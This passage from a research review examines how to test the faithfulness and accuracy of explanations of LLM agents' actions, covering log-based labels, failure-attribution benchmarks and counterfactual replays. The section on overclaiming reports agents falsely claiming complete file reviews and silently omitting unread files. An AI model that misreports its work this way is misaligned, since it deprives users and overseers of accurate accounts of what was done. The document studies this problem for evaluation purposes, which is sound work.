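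Yang and colleagues got much better results with a newer and larger model, GPT-6 Astra. In a test on 2,356 claims, it caught 60% of those the annotators had identified as unfaithful when it was simply asked to find them. With a procedure based on the kinds of error the researchers had found, it caught 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were flagged correctly. These results may overstate how well the procedure works, since the researchers acknowledge that their annotations could share errors with it. The two studies used different models, instructions and ways of choosing claims, so we can't tell which of these explains the improvement. Anyone who uses a model checker should hand-code a sample of the claims it has judged, including some it passed.

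Software can also help people check claims. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a tool that links each claim to the actions, files and tests behind it, so a reviewer can start from the claim and trace its evidence. In one example, an agent added a function to a code library and ran two sets of tests, and the links showed which behaviour each set had covered. Fixed code extracts the records, but a model groups them and draws the links. Because some links may be wrong, the tool keeps the original records one click away. The paper demonstrates the tool on two sessions and does not measure how often the links were right.

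### Building the explanation from a checked record

The procedure so far starts with a finished explanation. Vineis and colleagues instead start with the log, build the structured report described earlier, and only then have a model write the explanation.

The method first converts the log into a standard sequence of steps. It keeps what the agent wrote, such as tool inputs and reflections, apart from what the environment returned, such as tool outputs and errors. For every requirement r in the user's goal and every step t, it then records three values:

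- βₜ(r): does the agent treat r as settled, judging by its next action?
- εₜⁱⁿᵗ(r): does something the agent itself wrote support r? (internal evidence)
- εₜᵉˣᵗ(r): does something the environment returned support r? (external evidence)

Each value is either "open" or "satisfied", and it counts as "satisfied" only if it has a pointer to the log. For β, the pointer must lead to the action that shows the commitment or to the user's goal, and for ε it must lead to an observation of the right kind. A language model proposes the values and pointers, and fixed code discards any pointer that breaks these rules. An optional check tests whether the cited text entails the requirement. Without this check, a valid pointer guarantees only that the evidence exists and is of the right type.

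Three yes-or-no values give eight combinations, each with its own label:

| Treated as settled? | Internal evidence? | External evidence? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | Fully Grounded |
| yes | yes | no | Self Grounded |
| yes | no | yes | Externally Grounded |
| no | no | no | Genuine Gap |
| yes | no | no | Ungrounded |
| no | yes | no | Missed Internal Evidence |
| no | no | yes | Missed External Evidence |
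| no | yes | yes | Missed Recognition |

In the first four rows, the agent's behaviour matches the evidence. The last four are mismatches. "Ungrounded" means the agent acted as if something were settled without evidence for it. The three "Missed" labels mean the agent had evidence and did not act on it.

If the flight agent wrote down no reasoning, there is no internal evidence, and the labels for its three requirements come out as follows:

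| Step | Refundable | Under £200 | Cheapest such fare |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0: the listing arrives; the agent next opens B's terms | Genuine Gap | Externally Grounded | Genuine Gap |
| t = 1: B's page fails; the agent next opens C's terms | Genuine Gap | Externally Grounded | Genuine Gap |
| t = 2: C's terms confirm a refund; the agent next books C | Externally Grounded | Externally Grounded | Ungrounded |

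Nothing in the log establishes that C was the cheapest refundable fare. The "Ungrounded" label at the last step and the claim-by-claim check of Account 1 both identify this problem. An explanation written from this report should mention it.

Some of these labels depend on judgement. The listing marks B and C as refundable, and if the assessor accepts this as evidence, "refundable" at t = 0 becomes Missed External Evidence. The assessor also infers the value of β from the agent's behaviour. The method would assign the same label whether the agent booked C because it thought C was the cheapest refundable fare or because it knew B might be cheaper and gave up on checking.

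The labels have two further weaknesses as a test of soundness. First, they don't distinguish missing evidence from contrary evidence. If B's page had loaded and confirmed a refund, "cheapest such fare" would still be Ungrounded at t = 2, even though the log would now show that the requirement was false. Second, a claim can be labelled "Self Grounded" on the strength of the agent's own statement. If the agent had written "C is the cheapest refundable fare" just before booking, that statement could count as internal evidence, and the mismatch would disappear. It is safer for an assessor to treat Self Grounded entries as unverified unless the requirement concerns something the agent can settle itself, such as the format of its answer.

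### How well the method reconstructs a run

Vineis and colleagues tested the method on 548 traces of agents answering questions with tools. For 116 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, they used traces from three agents. Two were their own: a ReAct agent, which alternates reasoning with tool use, and a plan-and-act agent, which plans, acts and then reflects. The third agent's traces came from TRAIL, an existing public collection. They also ran their own two agents on 100 HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts.

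For comparison, the same model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, also produced reports from a single prompt. It received the same standardised trace, requirements and format to fill in. The only difference was that it worked without the separate stages and checks. Even with up to 20 attempts per trace, it failed to produce a report for 14 of the 548 traces, whereas the staged method produced one for every trace.

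To score the reports, human annotators worked through 32 of the traces and filled in the same format by hand. The score is called NFI, for "normalized faithfulness of the intermediate representation". "Faithfulness" here means agreement with a person's reading of the log, so it is closest to soundness. If Hₜ is the set of requirements in the human reference at step t and Gₜ is the corresponding set in the generated report, then

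NFI = Σₜ matched(Gₜ, Hₜ) ÷ Σₜ |Hₜ|

where "matched" counts the reference entries that the generated report gets right. The flight table above has three steps and three requirements, so it has nine entries. Suppose a generated report makes two mistakes at the last step. It labels "cheapest such fare" as Externally Grounded, and it gives "refundable" the correct label but cites the listing instead of C's terms page. Both entries fail, and the NFI is 7 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.78.

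The staged method averaged 0.816 over 32 reports, and the single prompt averaged 0.061 over 31. The single prompt had failed on one trace. The staged method scored higher on all 31 traces that had both reports.

The direction of this result is convincing, but the size of the gap is misleading. An entry counts only if every part of it is right, including the pointer. Suppose an entry has five parts and errors in them are independent. A report with 96% of its parts right would then score 0.96⁵ ≈ 0.82, and one with 57% right would score 0.57⁵ ≈ 0.06. These percentages are illustrative, but they show how a strict matching rule can turn a moderate difference into a thirteenfold one.

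The human reference also used the method's format and conventions. For example, β at step t depends on the action at step t + 1. A report that consistently assigned β to the wrong step could describe the run sensibly and still score close to zero. This might help explain why 74% of the single-prompt reports scored exactly zero. Human readers still judged 87% of the narratives written from those reports to be at least partly faithful to the trace, which would be surprising if the reports were as bad as their score of 0.061 suggests.

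The formula measures only how much of the reference a report recovers. It doesn't separately penalise entries that the reference lacks, so it wouldn't necessarily reveal invented ones. The baseline was also a small, cheap model. GPT-6 Astra caught 60% with a one-line request in the study by Yang and colleagues, which suggests that a stronger model might do much better from a single prompt.

The method's scores also varied by agent, from 0.904 on the ReAct traces and 0.842 on the plan-and-act traces to 0.644 on the eight TRAIL traces. A likely reason for the low TRAIL score is that its logs mostly record the agent's reasoning and don't show explicit calls to outside tools, which leaves little external evidence to cite. Length doesn't explain the score, since all eight traces had ten steps or fewer. The TRAIL traces were also the only ones from an agent the researchers had not built, so 0.644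 may be the more relevant figure for anyone planning to use the method on someone else's logs, though eight traces is a very small sample.

Question answering is also a favourable setting because the goal is usually clear and the evidence is text that either contains the answer or doesn't. An agent that books flights or edits software changes things in the world, and a log may show only indirectly whether it met requirements such as "the program works".

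### What soundness leaves open

Every mark depends on the log. Kim and colleagues note that the hooks they use to record an agent's actions may miss some kinds of tool call, so they also keep the full transcript and record any rows they can't interpret. Without such safeguards, a missing entry might mean either that the agent didn't do something or that the action wasn't recorded. Reasons are especially likely to be missing. Only 11.5% of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained a separate reasoning entry, and the median entry was 40 characters long.

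An explanation can also pass every check while omitting something important. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models tasks that involved reviewing a set of files and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the agent. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed a complete review, which a claim-by-claim check would catch. In another 27.5% of them, it didn't mention the gap, and every claim in such a report could be true.

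The omissions can be harmful. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file. To catch omissions, an assessor can start from the user's request instead of the explanation, list each thing the user asked for, and check what the log and the explanation show about it. Splitting the goal into requirements, as Vineis and colleagues do, works well for this.

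Leaving things out isn't a fault in itself. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, the median run had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. A report that covered everything would be as long as the log. The traveller needs to know about B's page because it affects whether to keep the ticket, but probably doesn't need to know the order in which the agent opened the pages.

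Even when the log is complete and supports every claim, it doesn't establish why the agent acted as it did. Accounts 2 and 3 pass every check here, but both would give the wrong reasons if the agent simply books the last fare whose page it opened. To find out whether it does, the assessor needs to see what the agent does when something changes.

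## Testing accuracy when the true reason is known

A log alone can't settle why an agent acted, but an assessor can try the explainer on agents whose reasons are already known.

For example, the assessor could write one simple agent that books the cheapest fare with a confirmed refund and another that books the last fare whose page it opened. The assessor then picks runs in which both agents book C and gives the explainer the logs. If it cites the confirmed refund both times, it is wrong about the second agent, however sensible the explanation sounds. Over many such runs, the score is a simple fraction:

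accuracy = explanations that give the true reason ÷ all explanations scored

The score describes the explainer as a whole, so one that is right 90% of the time may still be wrong about the booking the traveller cares about.

Failed runs allow a similar test. Researchers identify the mistake that caused the failure, or plant one themselves, and count how often the explainer points to it.

### Agents with built-in reasons

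In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) used rule-based agents in a search-and-rescue game with 20 rooms, some with rubble that may hide victims. An engineer clears rubble and a medic rescues victims. Under the "rescue" strategy, the agents deal with rubble and victims as they find them, while under "search" they explore every room first. Because the researchers wrote the rules, they could look up the strategy and goal behind every move.

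Their method produces an explanation in three steps:

1. Fit a decision tree to the agent's behaviour. The training procedure repeatedly collects situations that the agent and the tree run into, and teaches the tree to copy the agent's choice in each.
2. For the move in question, follow the tree from its root to the leaf that gives the action. The path is a list of conditions, such as whether a certain room contains rubble.
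3. Turn the path into plain sentences and ask a language model to explain the move from them.

The trees matched the agents' moves 83% to 100% of the time, and the method explains only moves on which the tree and the agent agree. For comparison, the researchers gave the language model either a sample of the agent's past states and actions instead of the tree path, or no information about the agent's behaviour beyond the current state and move.

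The most revealing test used ambiguous states, where the current move fits both strategies but the next move would differ. One domain expert scored GPT-4's explanations by hand, and each figure below is based on 20 explanations. "Kind of goal" means, for example, going to rubble rather than an unexplored room, and "exact goal" means the particular room.

| True strategy | What the language model received | Strategy correct | Kind of goal correct | Exact goal correct |
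|---|---|---|---|---|
| rescue | tree path | 90% | 85% | 85% |
| rescue | sampled behaviour | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| rescue | current state and move only | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| search | tree path | 90% | 80% | 35% |
| search | sampled behaviour | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| search | current state and move only | 0% | 5% | 0% |

Without the tree, the language model never identified the search strategy, because it treated any agent in a rescue game as trying to rescue people. The same assumption gave it a score of 70% on the rescue agents, even without information about how they usually behaved. A test of only rescue agents would have rewarded this guess. Assessors should therefore include agents with unusual motives, and report how well the explainer does when given only the task and the current move.

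Zhang, Guo and colleagues also included agents that ignored both rubble and victims and moved in a fixed pattern. The explanations identified this strategy 80% of the time when generated with the tree path, 5% with sampled behaviour, and 0% with neither.

The 35% for exact goals under "search" shows why it helps to score the parts of a reason separately. An explanation could correctly say that the engineer was exploring and still name the wrong room. The tree path seems to have made this error more likely in some cases. When a search agent was one step from its goal, explanations based on the path named the right room 70% of the time, compared with 95% with sampled behaviour and 90% with neither. This is probably because the path lists only the conditions the tree checked, while the other two versions included the whole map.

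With 20 explanations per cell, these figures are rough. A score of 18 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of about 70% to 97%, and 7 out of 20 with about 18% to 57%. The gap between 90% and zero is far too large to be chance, but the tree may not be the only cause. The prompt with the tree path told the language model that the agent might not be acting optimally. The other two prompts for this game did not, and they described the rooms as rows of ones and zeros instead of sentences. The prompts also included one worked example of each strategy, which in effect gave the model the list of possible answers.

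In a larger check, GPT-4o ranked the three versions against the true reasons, using 100 samples per setting across three games and four language models. The tree-path version usually came first, but in Pacman, with GPT-4 writing the explanations, it ranked first for correctness in only 32% of cases, compared with 40% for the version without behavioural information.

The researchers also asked the language model to predict the agent's next move from the explanation it had just written. In the ambiguous search states, it was right 90% of the time with the tree path, 5% with sampled behaviour and 30% with neither. On the fixed-pattern agents, the version with sampled behaviour predicted 65% of moves correctly but named the strategy only 5% of the time. It identified that the agent kept moving north and south, but not why. A correct prediction is therefore weak evidence that the explanation gave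 the right reason.

### How people responded to the explanations

Zhang, Guo and colleagues then tested the explanations on 29 people, mostly university students. Participants watched an animation of an agent's moves, predicted its next move, read an explanation and predicted again. Some explanations came from the tree-path method, some from the sampled-behaviour version and some from a human expert. Others were the raw tree path in words.

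Participants predicted significantly better with the tree-path explanations than with the raw path, the sampled-behaviour explanations or no explanation. How much better is unclear, because the paper's main text and its appendix attach the same three odds ratios to different comparisons:

| Tree-path explanation compared with | Odds ratio in the main text | Odds ratio in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
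| no explanation | 4.01 | 14.15 |
| sampled-behaviour explanation | 14.15 | 18.14 |
| raw tree path | 18.14 | 4.01 |

If participants in a comparison condition were right half the time, an odds ratio of 4.01 would mean being right about 80% of the time, and 14.15 about 93%. The appendix may be the correct version, because 14.15 has the smallest standard error, which would fit the comparison with no explanation, since that condition had roughly four times as many answers. Some of the gain over no explanation could also come from answering the same question a second time.

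The tree-path and human explanations did not differ significantly (p = 0.455). Zhang, Guo and colleagues take this to mean that the tree-path explanations performed on a par with those of experts, but the test was too weak to establish that. It relied on the 16 cases where only one explanation led to a correct prediction, and even a 12–4 split in favour of the expert would not have been significant.

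People's preferences did not follow accuracy. Participants clearly preferred the tree-path explanations to the raw path, and the human explanations to the tree-path ones. But they showed no significant preference for the tree-path explanations over the sampled-behaviour ones, even though the sampled-behaviour ones had led to far worse predictions. In interviews, some participants said they knew that a sampled-behaviour explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but liked it as much or more, because it could have been true of some other agent. An assessor who asked only which explanation people found more helpful would have missed most of the difference in accuracy.

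Participants also marked anything in an explanation that looked false or illogical. Their marks were not significantly related to whether the explanation contained invented facts (odds ratio 1.62, p = 0.609). The researchers conclude that people can't reliably detect them. That may be right, but the 95% interval implied by their figures runs from about 0.26 to 10, so participants could still have been fairly good at it. Even so, the study gives no grounds for relying on readers to catch invented facts.

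### Finding the mistake behind a failed run

The mistake that causes a run to fail often occurs before the failure becomes visible. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which one agent retrieved film rankings at step 12, another compared two top-ten lists at step 16, and the system answered at step 19 that the lists shared five films. The correct count was six. The rankings were fine, but the comparison had left out a film, so the mistake was at step 16.

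Researchers call the task of finding such a step failure attribution. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the target with a thought experiment. Take a failed run τ and replace the mistaken action at step t with a correct one. Keep everything before it the same and let the later steps adapt. Call the result τ⁽ᵗ⁾. If τ⁽ᵗ⁾ succeeds, the mistake at t was a decisive error. A run may have several, so the target is the earliest:

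t* = min { t : τ fails and τ⁽ᵗ⁾ succeeds }

The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. In 126 of the runs, an algorithm had assembled the team of agents, and none of these runs has more than ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and range from 5 to 130 steps. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run.

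An explainer can get credit for naming the right agent, the exact step, or a step within some distance of it. Naming the agent is easier. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may act many times in one run, so an explainer can name the right agent but the wrong action.

Early results were poor. With GPT-4o as the explainer, the best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for naming the step was right 14.2% of the time. On the algorithm-generated runs, the model found the exact step 12.5% to 13.5% of the time when given the whole log in one prompt, compared with 19% for random guessing. Aggregate results were better, with every method correctly identifying which agent made decisive errors most often across the Magentic-One runs. That may be all a developer needs when deciding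 what to fix first.

Newer methods trace how each step uses the results of earlier ones. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) first has a language model describe how the task should go, without seeing the intermediate steps, so that the agent's faulty reasoning doesn't shape the expectation. It then looks for steps that depart from the expectation, separates those that introduce an error from those that pass one on, and assesses whether fixing each candidate step would have made the run succeed. It found the exact step in 46.0% of algorithm-generated runs and 29.1% of hand-crafted ones. These are the best scores on each set, and they come from different underlying models. The model that scored 46.0% on the algorithm-generated runs scored 25.9% on the hand-crafted ones.

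DeFA, from October 2026, also maps the dependencies between steps, then traces how each suspected error spread. It reached 52.7% on all 184 runs together. The two FALAT scores from that one model average about 40% when weighted by the number of runs, but the two methods used different models, so the results aren't directly comparable. Deng and colleagues also tested DeFA on 300 runs from Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark built by planting errors. The table compares DeFA with a single prompt containing the whole log, both using the model GLM-5.2.

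| Benchmark | Method | Exact step | Within 1 step | Within 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | single prompt | 17.9% | 46.7% | 68.5% |
| Who&When | DeFA | 52.7% | 57.1% | 71.7% |
| Who&When Pro | single prompt | 69.7% | 80.0% | 89.3% |
| Who&When Pro | DeFA | 80.3% | 89.3% | 95.3% |

On Who&When, DeFA's lead over the single prompt shrinks from 35 points to 10 if an answer one step off counts as right, and to 3 if an answer three steps off does. With another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the single prompt was ahead at three steps. So the single prompt often picked a step near the right one. That may be good enough for a developer who will read the surrounding log anyway, but an explanation that names the wrong action is still inaccurate. Near-miss scores also mean little on short runs, since always guessing step 5 in a ten-step run is never more than five steps off.

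Long runs are still hard. On Who&When runs of 33 to 130 steps, DeFA found the exact step only 17.2% of the time. That was better than every method it was compared with, but people are most likely to need help with logs of this length.

An explanation also needs more than the location of the error. On the Who&When Pro runs, DeFA located the exact step 80.3% of the time but assigned the right category of error, such as a wrong tool parameter, only 41.0% of the time. Even a correct category describes the error but doesn't explain why the agent made it. Some methods don't attempt to give a reason. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to rank steps using the internal activations of a language model that reads the log. It reports exact-step gains of 5.65 and 9.19 percentage points over the strongest alternative on the two parts of Who&When, but the output is a ranking with no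 account of what happened.

Imperfect diagnoses can still help improve an agent. Deng and colleagues fed DeFA's output into a system that rewrites an agent's instructions after failures. Accuracy on 100 new spreadsheet tasks was 6 to 15 points higher than with the system's original failure analysis. A 6-point gain on 100 tasks could easily be noise, but accuracy was higher in all four settings they tried.

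### Planted errors

Labelling failed runs by hand is slow. The three Who&When experts spent about 84 hours on 184 runs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) calls such labels costly and often ambiguous, because finding the decisive step can take expertise in the task's subject.

The alternative is to insert an error at a chosen step of a successful run and keep the run if it now fails. *AgenTracer* (2025) treats the inserted error as decisive by definition. It also corrects steps in failed runs to see which correction makes them succeed. Together, the two procedures produced more than 2,000 labelled runs.

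The label assumes that the run would have succeeded without the inserted error. Agents often behave differently when they repeat a task, so the run might have failed the second time anyway. *Aegis* (2025) addresses this by starting from successful runs that are deterministic. However, some of its runs contain several inserted errors, and its labels list all of them, including any that made no difference to the outcome.

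Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. The same model with the same single prompt scored 17.9% on Who&When, which has natural errors, and 69.7% on Who&When Pro, which has planted ones. A corrupted step in an otherwise successful run may stand out more than an agent's own mistake, which tends to fit the reasoning around it. Run length could explain some of the gap, and Who&When Pro also accepts more than one answer for some runs. An explainer that reaches 80% accuracy on planted errors may therefore do worse on real failures.

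### Whether there is one decisive step

The decisive step is unique "by definition", as Jin and colleagues write, because the definition picks the earliest candidate. They add that other steps may also contain errors. To apply the definition, someone must first decide which actions were mistakes and what a correct action would have been.

Suppose B was refundable and its page would have loaded on a second try. In that case the flight run failed, because the user asked for the cheapest refundable fare. One analyst might blame a₂, where the agent opened C's terms instead of trying B again. Another might see nothing wrong with checking C while B's page was down, and blame a₃, where the agent booked C without retrying B or asking the user. The run would have succeeded if either step had been corrected. The analysts agree on every fact in the log but disagree about how a competent agent should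 have behaved.

Annotation guidelines settle such questions by convention. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), annotators could mark several steps per run. They did not count a first failed search as an error, but if the agent repeated the same query and got the same result, they marked every repeat. Under that rule, retrying B's page in the flight run might count as an error, even though the first analyst wanted the agent to retry it.

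*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much experts agree when nobody asks them to reach a consensus. Three experts independently reviewed 289 failed runs and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%. Some of the disagreement came from different ideas about good strategy, such as whether an agent should search the web before writing code.

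Experts may agree on the main cause more than 16.2% of the time. They could mark as many steps as they liked, so one expert with a low threshold would add many steps that nobody else marked. Some of those marks may also be mistakes. Still, the figures make it hard to treat the single labels in Who&When as facts about the runs. Its annotators discussed their uncertain cases until they agreed, which produces one answer per run without showing that the other answers were wrong.

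In and colleagues propose ranking steps by how many experts marked them, and scoring an explainer on how closely its own ranking matches. The score runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top of the list. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on hand-crafted systems, where a random ranking scored 0.13, and 0.79 on automatically generated ones, where random scored 0.31. The researchers conclude that earlier poor results came from the benchmarks' assumption of a single answer and not from weakness in the models. Their results support this only in part, because models do much better than chance when the scoring allows for several answers, but a score of 0.44 could still reflect some weakness. Measuring how well one expert's ranking predicts those of the other two would show how high a score is realistic.

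Some failures may have no single decisive step. If the flight agent had misread the budget and confused two dates, correcting either mistake alone would leave the booking wrong. Rafi and colleagues allow for this by defining the target as the smallest set of steps whose correction would make the run succeed, though they test FALAT only against single-step labels. They also acknowledge that errors spread over many interacting steps may not fit even this definition.

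The safest course for an assessor is to accept any step that a competent annotator can defend, and to report the exact-match score alongside how often annotators agree with each other. An explainer that finds the labelled step half the time looks poor if annotators nearly always agree, but quite good if they agree only half the time.

### From simple agents to learned ones

Both kinds of test need cases where someone has established the true reason, and these cases are simpler than most real ones. Each rescue agent follows one strategy at a time, and its rules concern rubble, victims and unexplored rooms. The decision tree sorts situations by these same features, and the language model receives them in plain words. Hand-written rules are also already close to a decision tree, so the method suits these agents unusually well. Zhang, Guo and colleagues note that their decision trees can't work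 from images or other unstructured inputs.

A large language model may choose a flight under many influences at once, including the wording of the request, the order of the listing and habits from its training. Some of these may not be anything a person would call a reason. Picking correctly between "search" and "rescue" does not show that an explainer can describe such a mixture, or recognise that no single reason fits. Agents trained towards a known goal, such as winning a game, are closer to the language model's case, but an agent can learn to pursue something other than what its trainers rewarded.

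For this reason, failing the test is more informative than passing it. If an explainer attributes a rescue motive to a search agent because people expect one, there is little reason to trust it with a more complicated agent. An explainer that passes has avoided this error but may still make others.

An assessor can narrow the gap by making the test agents resemble the real one. For the flight agent, this could mean using the same language model and tools but adding a hidden instruction to book the last fare whose page it opened. The assessor would first have to vary the order of the pages to confirm that the agent follows the instruction, then remove the instruction from the log before the explainer reads it. The explainer would then read realistic logs, and the assessor would know the reason for each booking. However, a person would have supplied that reason, and without the instruction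 the agent may book differently and for other reasons.

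## Testing accuracy when the true reason is unknown

Nobody planted a reason in the agent that booked the traveller's flight, so an assessor can't check explanations of that booking against a known answer. But an explanation implies something about what the agent would have done in slightly different circumstances, and the assessor can often create those circumstances and see what the agent does. If the agent booked C because B's page failed to load, it should usually stop booking C when B's page loads.

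### Changing the factor that the explanation cites

The test takes five steps:

1. Write down what each explanation implies the agent will do if one factor changes.
2. Restore the run to the point just before that factor came in.
3. Change the factor and hold everything else fixed.
4. Let the agent continue from there, and repeat this several times.
5. Run the same number of replays without the change.

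In the flight run, the factor is the error on B's page. The assessor restores the run to the moment when the agent asks for B's terms and returns a page that confirms a refund instead. The request, the listing and C's terms stay the same. Suppose the agent now books B in 9 of 10 replays, but books C in all 10 replays where B's page still fails.

| Account | Reason it gives for booking C | Implied booking if B's terms load | Replays it gets right |
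|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C was the cheapest refundable fare | B | 9 of 10 |
| 2 | C was refundable and under £200 | C | 1 of 10 |
| 3 | B's terms would not load | B | 9 of 10 |

Account 2's reasons hold whether or not B's page loads, so they imply that the agent would still book C. Someone could later defend Account 2 by saying it was based on the assumption that no cheaper fare qualified, so evaluators should write down the predictions before the replays start. Account 1 does as well as Account 3, because an agent that wanted the cheapest refundable fare would also take B once the terms confirmed a refund. Account 1 is still wrong that the agent read B's terms, so an explanation can pass this test and fail the check against the log.

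Ten replays give only a rough estimate. For a proportion p̂ from n replays, the 95% Wilson interval is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If the agent books B 9 times out of 10, the interval for its true rate is about 0.60 to 0.98, so it might book B nearly every time or only three times in five. The interval narrows to about 0.74 to 0.97 for 27 out of 30, and to about 0.83 to 0.94 for 90 out of 100.

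The number of replays an assessor needs depends on the question. Ten of each kind are enough to show that the page failure matters here, because the confidence interval for the rate of booking B when the page fails (0 of 10) has an upper limit of about 0.28. Distinguishing an agent that books B 90% of the time from one that books it 70% of the time would take roughly 60 replays of each.

Account 3 also isn't the only explanation that passes the test. If the agent books B as soon as it has read B's terms, then B is also the last fare it opened, so "it books the last fare it opened" passes too. A second set of replays can distinguish between the two explanations. The assessor lets B's terms load, then makes the agent open C's terms before it chooses. Account 3 implies that the agent will book B, while the last-page rule implies that it will book C.

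### Holding the rest fixed

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) lists five ways to intervene on a run: redraw the agent's action from the same context, force a different action, replace an observation, edit the history, or swap the model. The flight test replaces an observation. Redrawing the action is the control, because any difference it produces is due to chance. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applies resampling to a model's written reasoning too.

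The control matters because many failures don't repeat. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, had agents do back-office work for a simulated online shop. Of 124 runs that failed at the first attempt, only 78 failed again in at least one of two fresh attempts. Canale and Soulis then asked 13 models to diagnose recurring failures by naming one step and a better action for it. They restored each run to that step, checked that every earlier observation came back byte for byte, and let the same agent continue five times with the new action and five times with its original one:

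causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

The highest score was 51.3 percentage points, over 62 failures. However, a working repair is limited evidence of what caused a failure. Cancelling C and booking B as a last step would repair the flight run regardless of why the agent booked C. Canale and Soulis accept that an effective repair need not address the earliest cause.

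Replays can differ from the original run if the saved state is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and used a fixed script in place of a model. Five copies restored from the same saved state always behaved alike, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the random-number generator's position, and restoring it removed every difference. A similar omission in the flight test could make C's page fail in the replays when it had loaded in the original. Comparing replays with each other would not reveal the problem, so the assessor should compare some unedited replays with the original run. The divergences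 never changed the script's final result, and nobody has measured whether they would change a model's.

The assessor also has to decide how far to let the agent run after an edit. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), on how agents manage their context, rejects rerunning the whole task. Doing so takes a lot of compute, and the results are hard to interpret because later steps can diverge for unrelated reasons. Its method samples a single decision many times, with and without the edit. This takes little compute but can miss delayed effects. The flight agent might open C's terms next whether or not B's page loads, and the difference would appear only when it books.

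*Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one of the ten documents that a search agent retrieved, keeps the log up to that step identical, and replays the run from there. It repeats this for every document in every search. The paper attributes any later change in the agent's behaviour to the deleted document alone. This is justified only if the agent would have repeated itself exactly with nothing deleted. If the agent varies between runs, the comparison also needs replays with nothing deleted.

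Replays of one run can explain only that run. Testing a claim about an agent's habits, such as "it favours fares near the top of the listing", requires many cases in which the advantage is assigned to an option at random. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) does this with shopping agents. It shuffles eight products on a page, assigns tags such as "Sponsored" at random, and varies prices, ratings and review counts, with 500 scenarios for each type of product. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) offers agents two products and applies a nudge to the first, the second or neither, in 1,500 configurations. It also repeats the experiment with ratings and prices matched. Either design would need few changes to work for fares.

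Counting cases in existing logs is a poor way to test an explanation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that 84.9% of successful attacks on agents in a safety benchmark arrived through responses from online services. But 84.6% of all the tasks they had labelled delivered the attack that way, so the figure is not evidence that agents handle such responses especially badly.

### Agreement between a surrogate and the agent

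A surrogate model predicts an action in every state, so an assessor can test it on existing runs:

agreement = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[surrogate(sᵢ) = agent(sᵢ)]

The term in brackets equals 1 when the agent and the surrogate choose the same action and 0 otherwise. The states s₁ to s_N should come from the agent's own runs, preferably runs not used to fit the surrogate.

Testing on states from other sources can give a misleading score. Randomly generated states may include many that the agent never meets, and a surrogate could do well on those and badly on real ones. States from the surrogate's own runs are no better, because its mistakes lead it to different states from the ones the agent reaches. If a surrogate of the flight agent never tried B's page, it would never reach the state after the error, which is the one the traveller is asking about.

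Even on the right states, an average can hide the errors that matter. If nine steps in ten are routine clicks, a surrogate that gets all the clicks right and every booking wrong scores 90%. An assessor should therefore report agreement on the important decisions separately. (Policy graphs, which summarise the states an agent passes through and the moves between them, have reliability measures of their own.)

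Perfect agreement still doesn't show that the surrogate has the agent's reasons. Suppose the flight agent opens fares marked refundable in order of price and stops at the first confirmed refund. Two different rules would then predict every booking:

| Situation | "Book the cheapest fare with a confirmed refund" | "Book the last fare opened" |
|---|---|---|
| B's page fails, C's terms confirm a refund | C | C |
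| B's terms confirm a refund, so the agent stops | B | B |
| B's terms rule out a refund, C's confirm one | C | C |
| B's terms confirm a refund, and the assessor makes the agent open C's too | B | C |

The rules agree on the first three situations, which the agent reaches on its own, and differ only in the fourth, which the assessor has to create. Agreement on visited states shows how well a surrogate describes the agent's usual behaviour, but finding out why the agent behaves that way can require testing it in states it would never reach on its own.

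### A warning from game-playing agents

Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most affect a neural network's output. Researchers have often used them to explain agents that play video games. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims that 11 papers had made about agents' behaviour using such maps. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

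Atrey, Clary and Jensen then tested explanations of this kind. They edited the state of the game instead of its pixels, so the game drew a normal screen for each new situation. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the maps highlighted a gap in the wall. A popular explanation was that the agent had learned to aim at such gaps. If so, the highlight should have followed the gap when the researchers moved it sideways. Instead, the highlight faded when the gap moved left and grew stronger when the gap moved right. Moving the ball and paddle sideways too did not restore the pattern.

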